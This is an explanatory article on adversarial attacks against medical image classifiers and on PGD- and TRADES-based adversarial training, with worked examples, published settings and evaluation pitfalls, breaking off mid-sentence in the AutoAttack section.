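# Adversarial training of medical image classifiers: robustness gained and accuracy lost on chest X-rays, dermoscopy and retinal OCT

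## What is an adversarial example, and why does it matter for medical images?

An adversarial example is an image altered by a small change computed to make a classifier get it wrong. The change can be too small to see. A classifier that correctly finds a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray may give the opposite answer, with near-total confidence, on a copy in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a few grey levels out of 255. Adversarial training has received the most attention of the many proposed defences, according to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It trains the network on new adversarial examples computed throughout training. This makes medical image classifiers harder to attack, but usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The size of both effects depends heavily on the network and the dataset.

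### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, an X-ray is 50,176 numbers and a skin photograph 150,528. A neural network passes these numbers through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and ends with one score z_k for each class k. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

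p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The multipliers in the chain are the network's weights, and training sets them. For each training image with true class y, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is 0 when the network gives the true class a probability of 1 and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little way against its slope.

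An attacker holds the model's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to find whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss.

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. Later layers combine edges into textures and textures into shapes. A residual network (ResNet) is a convolutional network built from blocks that each add their output to their input. These shortcuts stop the gradient from fading on its way back through many layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers. Between layers, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each feature over the current batch of training images, divides by the standard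 deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the network uses stored averages instead, which depend on the images it was trained on.

### Budgets, attackers and scores

For an image x with true label y and a classifier f, Dong and colleagues define an adversarial example as x̂ = x + δ such that f(x̂) ≠ y and the distance between x and x̂ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Most work on medical images measures this distance by the L∞ norm, the largest single-pixel difference. With a budget of 4/255, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than 4 grey levels.

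Papers report the perturbation budget, ε, on different scales. Many use pixel values divided by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the ε = 0.004 that *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* mentions is about 1/255 (0.004 × 255 = 1.02), and 8/255 appears as 0.031. Others use pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where the same ε allows half as large a change to the original pixels. For example, 0.02 is about 5/255 on the first scale and 2.5/255 on the second.

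Such small changes can matter because networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny effects add up, according to an explanation that Dong and colleagues trace to Goodfellow and colleagues. For example, a simple classifier might score a 224 by 224 greyscale image with a weighted sum of its pixels, where each weight is +0.001 or −0.001. Random noise of one grey level per pixel mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.2. If an attacker instead matches the sign of each pixel change to the sign of its weight, all 50,176 contributions point the same way and the score moves by about 50. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows how a classifier can stay accurate under random noise and still fail under a computed change of the same size. The standard attacks follow the pixel gradient in this way. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, and projected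 gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute that gradient exactly. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, but can estimate the gradient from the network's answers to many queries. Another black-box method is to train a substitute network and attack that, since the altered images may also fool the target. Dong and colleagues call this substitute method "no-box" because it needs no queries, but most other papers classify it as black-box.

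Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a particular attack with a particular budget, and it is hard to interpret unless both are stated. Medical test sets often have many more images of one class than another, so they call for two more measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. On 90 benign moles and 10 melanomas, a classifier that always answers "benign" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a random one and 0 for one that is exactly backwards.

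### The three kinds of image

Chest X-rays are greyscale projections of the whole chest. Some datasets label each image only as pneumonia or normal, while others cover many findings. The best known of the latter is ChestX-ray14. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) describes it as 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with 14 disease labels and a "no finding" label. One patient can have several findings, so classifiers for such datasets usually give each finding its own probability, and these probabilities need not add up to 1.

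Dermoscopy produces colour close-ups of the skin through a lighted magnifier. The usual task is to separate melanoma from benign moles, though some datasets have labels for more kinds of lesion.

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to build a cross-section of the retina, in which the layers of tissue appear as bands. Classifiers usually sort these scans into four classes: choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina), diabetic macular oedema (fluid in the central retina), drusen (deposits under the retina, often an early sign of macular degeneration) and normal. OCT is easy to confuse in this literature with fundus photography, which is also used to diagnose retinal disease but takes a colour picture of the back of the eye.

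### The first attacks on medical classifiers

Work on adversarial examples in medical imaging began in earnest in 2018. Dong and colleagues credit Paschali and colleagues with the first systematic white-box tests on medical models that year. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues set out the case for concern in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They built three classifiers modelled on well-known systems of the time: one for diabetic retinopathy severe enough to need referral (on fundus photographs, not OCT), one for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, and one for melanoma on dermoscopy. Each was a ResNet-50 first trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, then trained further on the medical images.

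They attacked each classifier with an invisible perturbation and with a visible patch. The invisible attack was PGD, with 20 steps and ε = 0.02. They do not give the pixel scale, so the limit on the perturbation could be about 5/255 or half that. The visible attack pasted a computed patch onto the image, and the same patch works on any image and at any position. As a control, they pasted patches made from the real images that the classifier had assigned to the target class with the most confidence. For the black-box versions, they computed the attack on a separately trained network of the same architecture.

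| Test images | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |
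| Patch from a real image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

*Accuracy, with AUC in brackets, in the experiments of Finlayson and colleagues.*

Under the white-box PGD attack, the classifiers were wrong on every image, with an average confidence of 100%. The control row shows that accuracy can be misleading. With a real-image patch, the chest X-ray classifier had an accuracy of 92.1% but an AUC of 0.539, barely better than chance at telling sick from healthy. Accuracy can be that high with such a low AUC only when one class dominates the test set.

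The black-box rows probably overstate how well such attacks work, because the attacker knew the exact architecture. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues made the attacker's task harder on chest X-rays by computing attacks on one architecture and testing them on another. Their gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to between 0 and 1% in the white-box setting, but only from 70–73% to 43–59% in the black-box setting. Two features of that experiment limit the comparison. The test set had 200 images, 107 of them without disease, so a classifier that always answered "no disease" would have scored 53.5%. The attacks also searched for the smallest change that would make the first network misclassify an image, instead of using a fixed perturbation budget, and changes just large enough to fool one network are less likely to fool another.

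### Who would attack, and how

Finlayson and colleagues looked for motives in the American healthcare economy, where one estimate they cite put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Doctors already "upcode", or choose the diagnosis codes that pay best. If insurers required an algorithm's confirmation before paying, a dishonest dermatologist could add invisible noise to images of harmless moles so that the algorithm approved surgery. They mention a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures without using AI. Insurers could alter mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for operations. A company running a cancer trial could alter the scans that measure tumour size; the median cancer drug in one study they cite had earned $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

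All of these cases are hypothetical. A fraudster could more simply submit somebody else's X-ray, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a swapped or recycled image by comparing it with earlier ones. An adversarial example is still recognisably an image of the right patient. The fraudster could also alter only borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway and a human reviewer would find nothing strange.

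Outsiders would first have to reach the images. Hospitals store and exchange them through a standard called DICOM, and *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) studies DICOM services that are reachable from the open internet. In its threat model, an attacker with no stolen password and no presence on the hospital's network could still inject false records and replace existing ones. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) also considers compromised image-processing systems and changes made in transit, though it too describes the danger as theoretical. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* covers a related threat, an insider who corrupts a pneumonia classifier's training data. Such data poisoning changes the model, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input.

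A white-box attacker has the model's weights, which looks much less realistic than having access to the image. A dermatologist who submits pictures to an insurer's system receives only an answer. *When Background Matters* (2026), on medical models that combine images and text, assumes a black-box attacker because clinical systems typically offer only a query interface. Dong and colleagues also consider black-box attacks closer to practice. A white-box attack would require public or leaked weights, or an attacker who works for the manufacturer.

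Researchers nonetheless test against the white-box attacker, partly because a classifier that withstood every change within the budget would also withstand attackers who had the same budget but knew less about the model. Secrecy is also a fragile defence. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical classifiers start from one of a few public networks, which makes a good substitute easier to build, and that hospital software is slow to change. In 2013, for example, most American hospitals still used a diagnosis coding scheme from 1978. They also favour defences outside the model, such as having the scanner store a cryptographic fingerprint of each image at capture. The fingerprint would expose later tampering with pixels, but not a patch stuck on the camera lens. A small L∞ budget doesn't cover patches either, because a patch can change its own pixels by any amount.

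A worst-case test can be worth running even where nobody would attack. If no change of up to 4/255 can alter the diagnosis, then no accidental change of that size can either, including faint sensor noise. The test gives no assurance about larger changes, and a different scanner or a blurred exposure can change pixels by much more than 4/255. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such natural shifts as a separate problem from deliberate ones. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can make a model generalise better even in a hospital perfectly protected from attack, but they did not test this.

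Regulators have started to ask about adversarial examples regardless of how likely an attack is. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the EU AI Act's accuracy and cybersecurity rules, lists them among the attacks that makers of high-risk systems must address "where appropriate". The high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

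The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers the same threat, which it calls "model evasion", in a non-binding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Its device centre plans to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reports. The law firm Hogan Lovells has noticed a sharp rise in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, although the firm's examples concern poisoning and data handling. In the draft, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training together with strict checks on input data to counter evasion. It also warns that the training may reduce accuracy, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage that trade-off.

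## How does PGD-based adversarial training work?

In each step of PGD-based adversarial training, the training program attacks the current batch of images with PGD. It then updates the model's weights using the attacked images and their original labels.

### The attacks: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the attacked image in a single step:

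x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value (+1 or −1), so a pixel moves by the full ε even where the gradient is close to zero. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the strongest attack within an L∞ budget, because the budget limits each pixel separately and moving one pixel less would not allow another to move more.

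In a real network, the slopes change as the pixels move, and a slope measured at the original image may be wrong by the time a pixel has moved by ε. The networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) were in fact less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. PGD therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) ]

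The step size is α, and t is the step number. Π projects the image back into the set of allowed images. For the L∞ norm, this means clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. Each pixel must also stay within the valid range, a limit that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) includes in its definition of the attack. With ε = 4/255, a pixel with a grey level of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, but a black pixel only from 0 to 4.

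The extra steps can make the attack much stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a network that had received standard training on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20-step PGD.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with two parts:

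min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that most raises the loss on a given image. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the images (E stands for the average). With ε = 0, the formula describes standard training.

If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it. But PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so a low loss under PGD doesn't prove that the image is safe from such changes. To see how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at different attacked images, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on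 gradients would do much better than PGD. These results are good evidence for using PGD in training, though they can't exclude rare images with higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

The outer part of training treats the attacked image as fixed when it updates the weights, even though the worst change δ depends on them. Danskin's theorem justifies this, since the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst δ. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

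### One training step, and what it costs

A single step of training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, for example 64 chest X-rays.
2. Hold the weights fixed, and start the attack either at the original images or at random points within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign, and clip. Repeat this K times.
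4. Pass the attacked images through the network with their original labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
5. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch, which the program will attack using the new weights.

PGD-based adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current network throughout training, rather than adding a fixed set to the training data. A fixed set would exploit the weaknesses of an earlier version of the network, and training could remove those weaknesses while creating others.

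Regenerating the examples is not enough if the attack is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it reached 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The network had overfitted to the restricted set of images that FGSM produces. After training on 7-step PGD, the same architecture reached 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues also noted that FGSM comes close to PGD at smaller budgets, where the loss is often nearly linear. The gap between the two may therefore be narrower at the budgets of a few grey levels that are common in medical imaging.

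PGD-based training is slow because each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one ordinary training step. With K attack steps and one weight update, it therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or 8 times for 7 steps and 11 times for 10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, report a similar figure of about ten times for 10-step PGD, so they had to try fewer combinations of training settings on some datasets, as few as 12 instead of 32. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, give a range of 2 to 10 times. The trained classifier takes no longer to classify an image, since its architecture is unchanged.

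### A worked example with two pixels

Consider a logistic model that looks for disease in an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a single score, the logit:

z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1

The probability of disease is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so a positive logit means "diseased". The image (0.50, 0.40) comes from a diseased patient. Its logit is 2.0 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.2 and its probability is 55%, so the model classifies it correctly by a small margin.

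The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is −(1 − p) times the weights, or −0.45 × (4, −2) = (−1.8, 0.9). To raise the loss, an attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With ε = 0.05, the attacked image is (0.45, 0.45). Its logit is 1.8 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the prediction changes to "healthy". Because this model is linear, FGSM finds the allowed image with the highest loss, and PGD would produce the same image.

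Now the model takes one training step on the attacked image, with the correct label "diseased" and a learning rate of 1. For this loss, each weight rises by (1 − p) times its pixel value, and the constant term b, initially −1, rises by (1 − p). On the attacked image, 1 − p is 0.525, so each weight rises by 0.525 × 0.45 = 0.236. The table compares this with a standard training step on the original image.

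| | Before | After a step on the original image | After a step on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (4, −2) | (4.225, −1.820) | (4.236, −1.764) |
| Constant term b | −1 | −0.550 | −0.475 |
| Logit of the original image | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Worst-case logit, ε = 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

*One update of the two-pixel model at learning rate 1.*

Both steps correct the flip, but the adversarial step leaves a wider margin, mainly because the model's error was larger on the attacked image and so it learned more from it. The difference is modest here because the original image was already close to the decision boundary. Suppose instead that an image has a logit of 5 and an attack can push it to −1. Then 1 − p is 0.007 on the original image and 0.73 on the attacked one, over 100 times as large. Standard training would learn almost nothing more from this image, even though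 the attack still succeeds.

Danskin's theorem can also be checked by hand in this example. The worst-case logit is z − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its slopes with respect to the two weights are 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 and 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, which equal the pixel values of the attacked image. Training on that image is therefore the same as training on the worst-case loss.

### Why a tiny budget is enough in a real image

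A budget of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, which is clearly visible. The attack on the model above needs a large budget because the model has so few pixels. In any linear model, an attack can shift the logit by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, so the smallest budget that can flip the answer is |z| / ‖w‖₁. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) bases its construction on this ratio. Here the ratio is 0.2 / 6 = 0.033, or 8.5/255.

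With more pixels, more tiny changes add up. But if the weights stayed equally large, the model would also become more sensitive to everything else. A fairer comparison keeps its sensitivity to random noise constant by fixing the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is √20, or about 4.5, in the two-pixel model. Spreading this evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale image gives each pixel a weight of only about ±0.02, but raises ‖w‖₁ from 6 to about 1,000. An attack with ε = 1/255 could then shift the logit by 3.9, compared with 0.02 in the two-pixel model. The larger shift is enough to reduce the probability of disease from 95% to 27%. Random noise of one grey level per pixel would typically shift the logit by less than 0.02 in either model.

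### Choosing the settings

The perturbation budget ε sets the size of the changes the network learns to withstand. Mądry and colleagues point out that it can't be arbitrarily large, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any image uniformly grey. The sensible limit for a medical image is much lower, since the signs of disease must stay visible. Raising ε also makes the task harder. When Mouton and colleagues doubled it from 4/255 to 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly further. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, some small networks failed to learn the task and gave the same answer for every image.

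A network usually does at least as well against attacks with a smaller budget than the one it trained on, but it may do worse against attacks with a larger one. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply just past the training budget.

The attack can start at the original image or at a random point near it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes both as standard. The *Torchattacks* (2020) library creates the random start by adding to each pixel a number chosen uniformly between −ε and ε. Random starts give the network more varied examples. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image and saw no benefit in using several, since each image gets a new start each time it reappears in training.

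The initial weights vary more between studies. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, first trained each network in the standard way and then continued with adversarial training. Li and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet. In both cases the network can already extract useful features when adversarial training begins, which probably reduces the number of compute-heavy adversarial steps needed. Mouton and colleagues started from scratch because they wanted to know which features a network learns from the medical images alone, and pretrained weights would have added features learned from other data.

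The loss can cover only attacked images or a mixture of attacked and original ones. Li and colleagues write the mixed version as

L_mix = a · L(θ, x_adv, y) + (1 − a) · L(θ, x, y)

with a weight a between 0 and 1. They call it "standard adversarial training", which is easy to confuse with standard training. In the two-pixel example, an equal mixture gives a worst-case logit of 0.59, between the 0.53 and 0.64 of the pure versions. On dermoscopy images, with results averaged over three common networks, mixing gained them about one percentage point of clean accuracy and lost about three under 20-step PGD.

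Mixing attacked and original images complicates batch normalisation, because the two kinds can produce features with different averages and spreads. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, add the two losses with equal weight but give each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers and share all other weights.

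Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training when the network did best on a separate validation set. A network can keep improving on original images while getting worse on attacked ones, so Mouton and colleagues used attacked validation images, which takes more computation. Rodriguez and colleagues stopped when neither loss nor accuracy improved.

### TRADES

TRADES separates the two aims of adversarial training more cleanly than a mixed batch does. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it was already wrong about the original image, or it was right but the image lay so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change could push it across. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

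L_TRADES = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy on the original image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities p and q differ:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

It is zero when they are identical. The true label appears only in the first term, so the second term rewards stable answers whether or not they are correct.

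In the two-pixel example, the attack moves the probability from 55% to 47.5%. The label flips, but the divergence is only 0.011. Even with β = 5, the second term adds only 0.06 to the loss, while the first adds 0.60. In the large linear model, where the probability falls from 95% to 27%, the divergence is about 1.05, so the second term adds 5.3 and the first only 0.05. The second term of the TRADES loss is therefore largest for images where the attack changes the probabilities a lot.

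The weight β sets the exchange rate between clean accuracy and stability. Zhang and colleagues, who write it as 1/λ, varied it on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and a budget of 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

*Effect of the TRADES weight in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.*

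The returns from raising β diminish quickly. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, an easier task, the same range of β reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The best value therefore depends on the dataset, and a β that works for photographs may not suit X-rays.

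TRADES also changes the attack slightly, usually maximising the divergence instead of the loss on the true label, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. This attack needs a random start because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient there is also zero and PGD would never change the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

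### Published settings and the reach check

In K steps of size α, PGD can change a pixel by at most Kα, and changes it by less if the pixel's gradient changes sign along the way. An attack that starts at the original image can therefore use the whole budget ε only if Kα is at least ε. *Reach* here means the ratio Kα/ε.

| Study | Images | ε | Step size α | Steps K | Reach Kα | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
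| Rodriguez and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 3/255 | 0.3/255 | 7 | 0.7ε | Attacked images only |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Dermoscopy | 1/255 | 0.1/255 | 5 | 0.5ε | Attacked images only |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Retinal OCT | 10/255 | 1/255 | 5 | 0.5ε | Attacked images only |
| Han and colleagues | Chest X-ray, knee MRI, lung CT | 1.3/255 (0.005) | 0.64/255 (0.0025) | 10 | 5ε | Original and attacked images |
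| Mouton and colleagues | Five types, including chest X-ray and OCT | 4/255 | Not stated | 10 | Unknown | TRADES, β = 5 |

*Training attacks in three studies of medical images.*

Li and colleagues are missing from the table because they limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 0.3, which has no exact equivalent in the L∞ norm. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image with pixels from 0 to 1, a change of this size would alter each pixel by only a fifth of a grey level, but an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels.

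Han and colleagues start at the original image and can reach the edge of the budget in two steps. The other eight steps allow pixels to change direction as the gradient changes. Mouton and colleagues would need a step of at least 0.4/255 to reach the edge of their budget from the original image.

If they start from the original image, Rodriguez and colleagues' attacks cannot reach their stated budgets. They can change a chest X-ray by at most 2.1 grey levels against a budget of 3, a skin image by at most 0.5 against a budget of 1, and an OCT scan by at most 5 against a budget of 10. However, the paper's general description of PGD uses a random starting point, which needs a separate calculation.

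Suppose a pixel starts at a random offset between −ε and ε and should move upwards. It reaches the upper edge only if its offset is already within Kα of it, which happens with probability Kα / 2ε. With a reach of 0.5ε, only 25% of pixels get there, and another 25% end up on the wrong side of their original value. Writing r for Kα / ε, the average movement in the intended direction is

(r − r²/4) · ε, for r between 0 and 2

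This comes to 0.44ε for a reach of 0.5ε and 0.58ε for a reach of 0.7ε, slightly worse than starting from the original image, where every pixel could move by 0.5ε or 0.7ε. With a random start, a check of the L∞ norm would also miss the problem, because some pixels do reach the edge and the largest single-pixel change is therefore the full ε.

The attack can reach the edge from every possible starting point only if Kα is at least 2ε. This is a strict standard, and Mądry and colleagues don't quite meet it either. Their CIFAR-10 training used 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, which gives a reach of only 1.75ε, but the average movement by the formula above is still 0.98ε.

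A step size of ε/10 can work if the attack takes enough steps. In a comparison in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), it performed best on average for L∞ attacks, but those attacks ran for 150 steps, enough to move a total of 15ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε, a total of 5ε, and the loss levelled off before the last step. The same shortfall occurred in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), where some standard step sizes left the effective budget well below ε until the step size was corrected.

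For testing, Rodriguez and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/10, which can reach the edge of the ε-ball from any starting point. Their networks were therefore trained against a weaker attack than the one used in testing, even at the same nominal ε. Training with an attack that could also reach the edge from any starting point would probably have made the networks more robust, but might have reduced their clean accuracy further.

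Two of these studies also appear to have sign errors in their printed formulas. Rodriguez and colleagues aimed their attacks at the class that the network considered least likely, which requires lowering the loss for that class, but the plus sign in their PGD formula would raise it. Han and colleagues print a plus sign in the weight update, where training has to subtract the gradient. Both errors are presumably in the text and not in the code, since the attacks fooled the networks and the training worked.

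## How is robustness measured, and when is a figure believable?

Besides the type of attack and its budget, a robust accuracy depends heavily on the number of steps and the step size. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a new test of a defence for CIFAR-10 photographs, a group of small residual networks with a reported robust accuracy of 48.4%. The budget was 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The networks and the budget stayed the same throughout, and only the attack changed:

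| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| Also 50 steps | 20% |
| Also 250 steps | 10% |
| Also three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original | 5% |

*One defence under increasingly strong attacks.*

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change.

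Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that trying every allowed change would often find the worst case in theory, but is usually infeasible. With a budget of 4/255, each pixel can take up to nine values, so a 224 by 224 greyscale X-ray has up to 9^50,176 allowed versions, a number with almost 48,000 digits.

Running several attacks can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if an image counts as robust only when the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose two attacks each leave a network with 60% accuracy. The combined figure is still 60% if the network misclassifies the same images under both attacks, but 20% if it misclassifies entirely different ones.

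Robustness to random disturbances is different from robustness to adversarial attacks. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, estimate how often a classifier stays correct under random changes such as blur. Motion blur reduced an 18-layer residual network's accuracy on images of bowel tissue from 90.7% to 40.2%. Random tests help predict everyday performance, but they seldom find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

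### Gradient masking and label leaking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead the attack, so the network looks robust but isn't. The two-pixel model from the worked example can show how this happens. Multiplying its weights and constant term by 100 raises the diseased image's logit from 0.2 to 20, but no logit changes sign, so the model still gives the same diagnosis for every possible image.

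The probability of disease is now so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic, which is common in deep learning, rounds it to exactly 1, so the gradient, −(1 − p) times the weights, is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, and so does PGD if it starts from the original. The model appears to withstand both attacks, but it still misdiagnoses the earlier attacked image, (0.45, 0.45), now with a logit of −10.

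*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports the same effect in a real CIFAR-10 network. The network's gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Designs can also mask gradients through operations that have no usable gradient, randomness in the network or its input, or long chains of repeated computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on such designs. According to the AutoAttack paper, PGD-based adversarial training was one of the few defences that nobody had defeated as of 2020.

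Label leaking can occur when a network trains on FGSM examples. FGSM uses the true label to decide which way to move each pixel, so the perturbation carries information about the label. In the two-pixel model, FGSM always darkens the first pixel and brightens the second if the patient is diseased, and does the opposite if the patient is healthy. A more flexible network can learn to recognise such patterns and infer the diagnosis from them. It may then be more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, while remaining defenceless against other attacks. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which withstood FGSM but not PGD, may be an example. Researchers can counter label leaking by computing the training attack from the network's own prediction instead of the true label, or by training on PGD examples with random starts, which follow a less predictable pattern.

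### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The first attack is a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically, so the user cannot weaken it by choosing a poor one. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the image that produced that highest loss.

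The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

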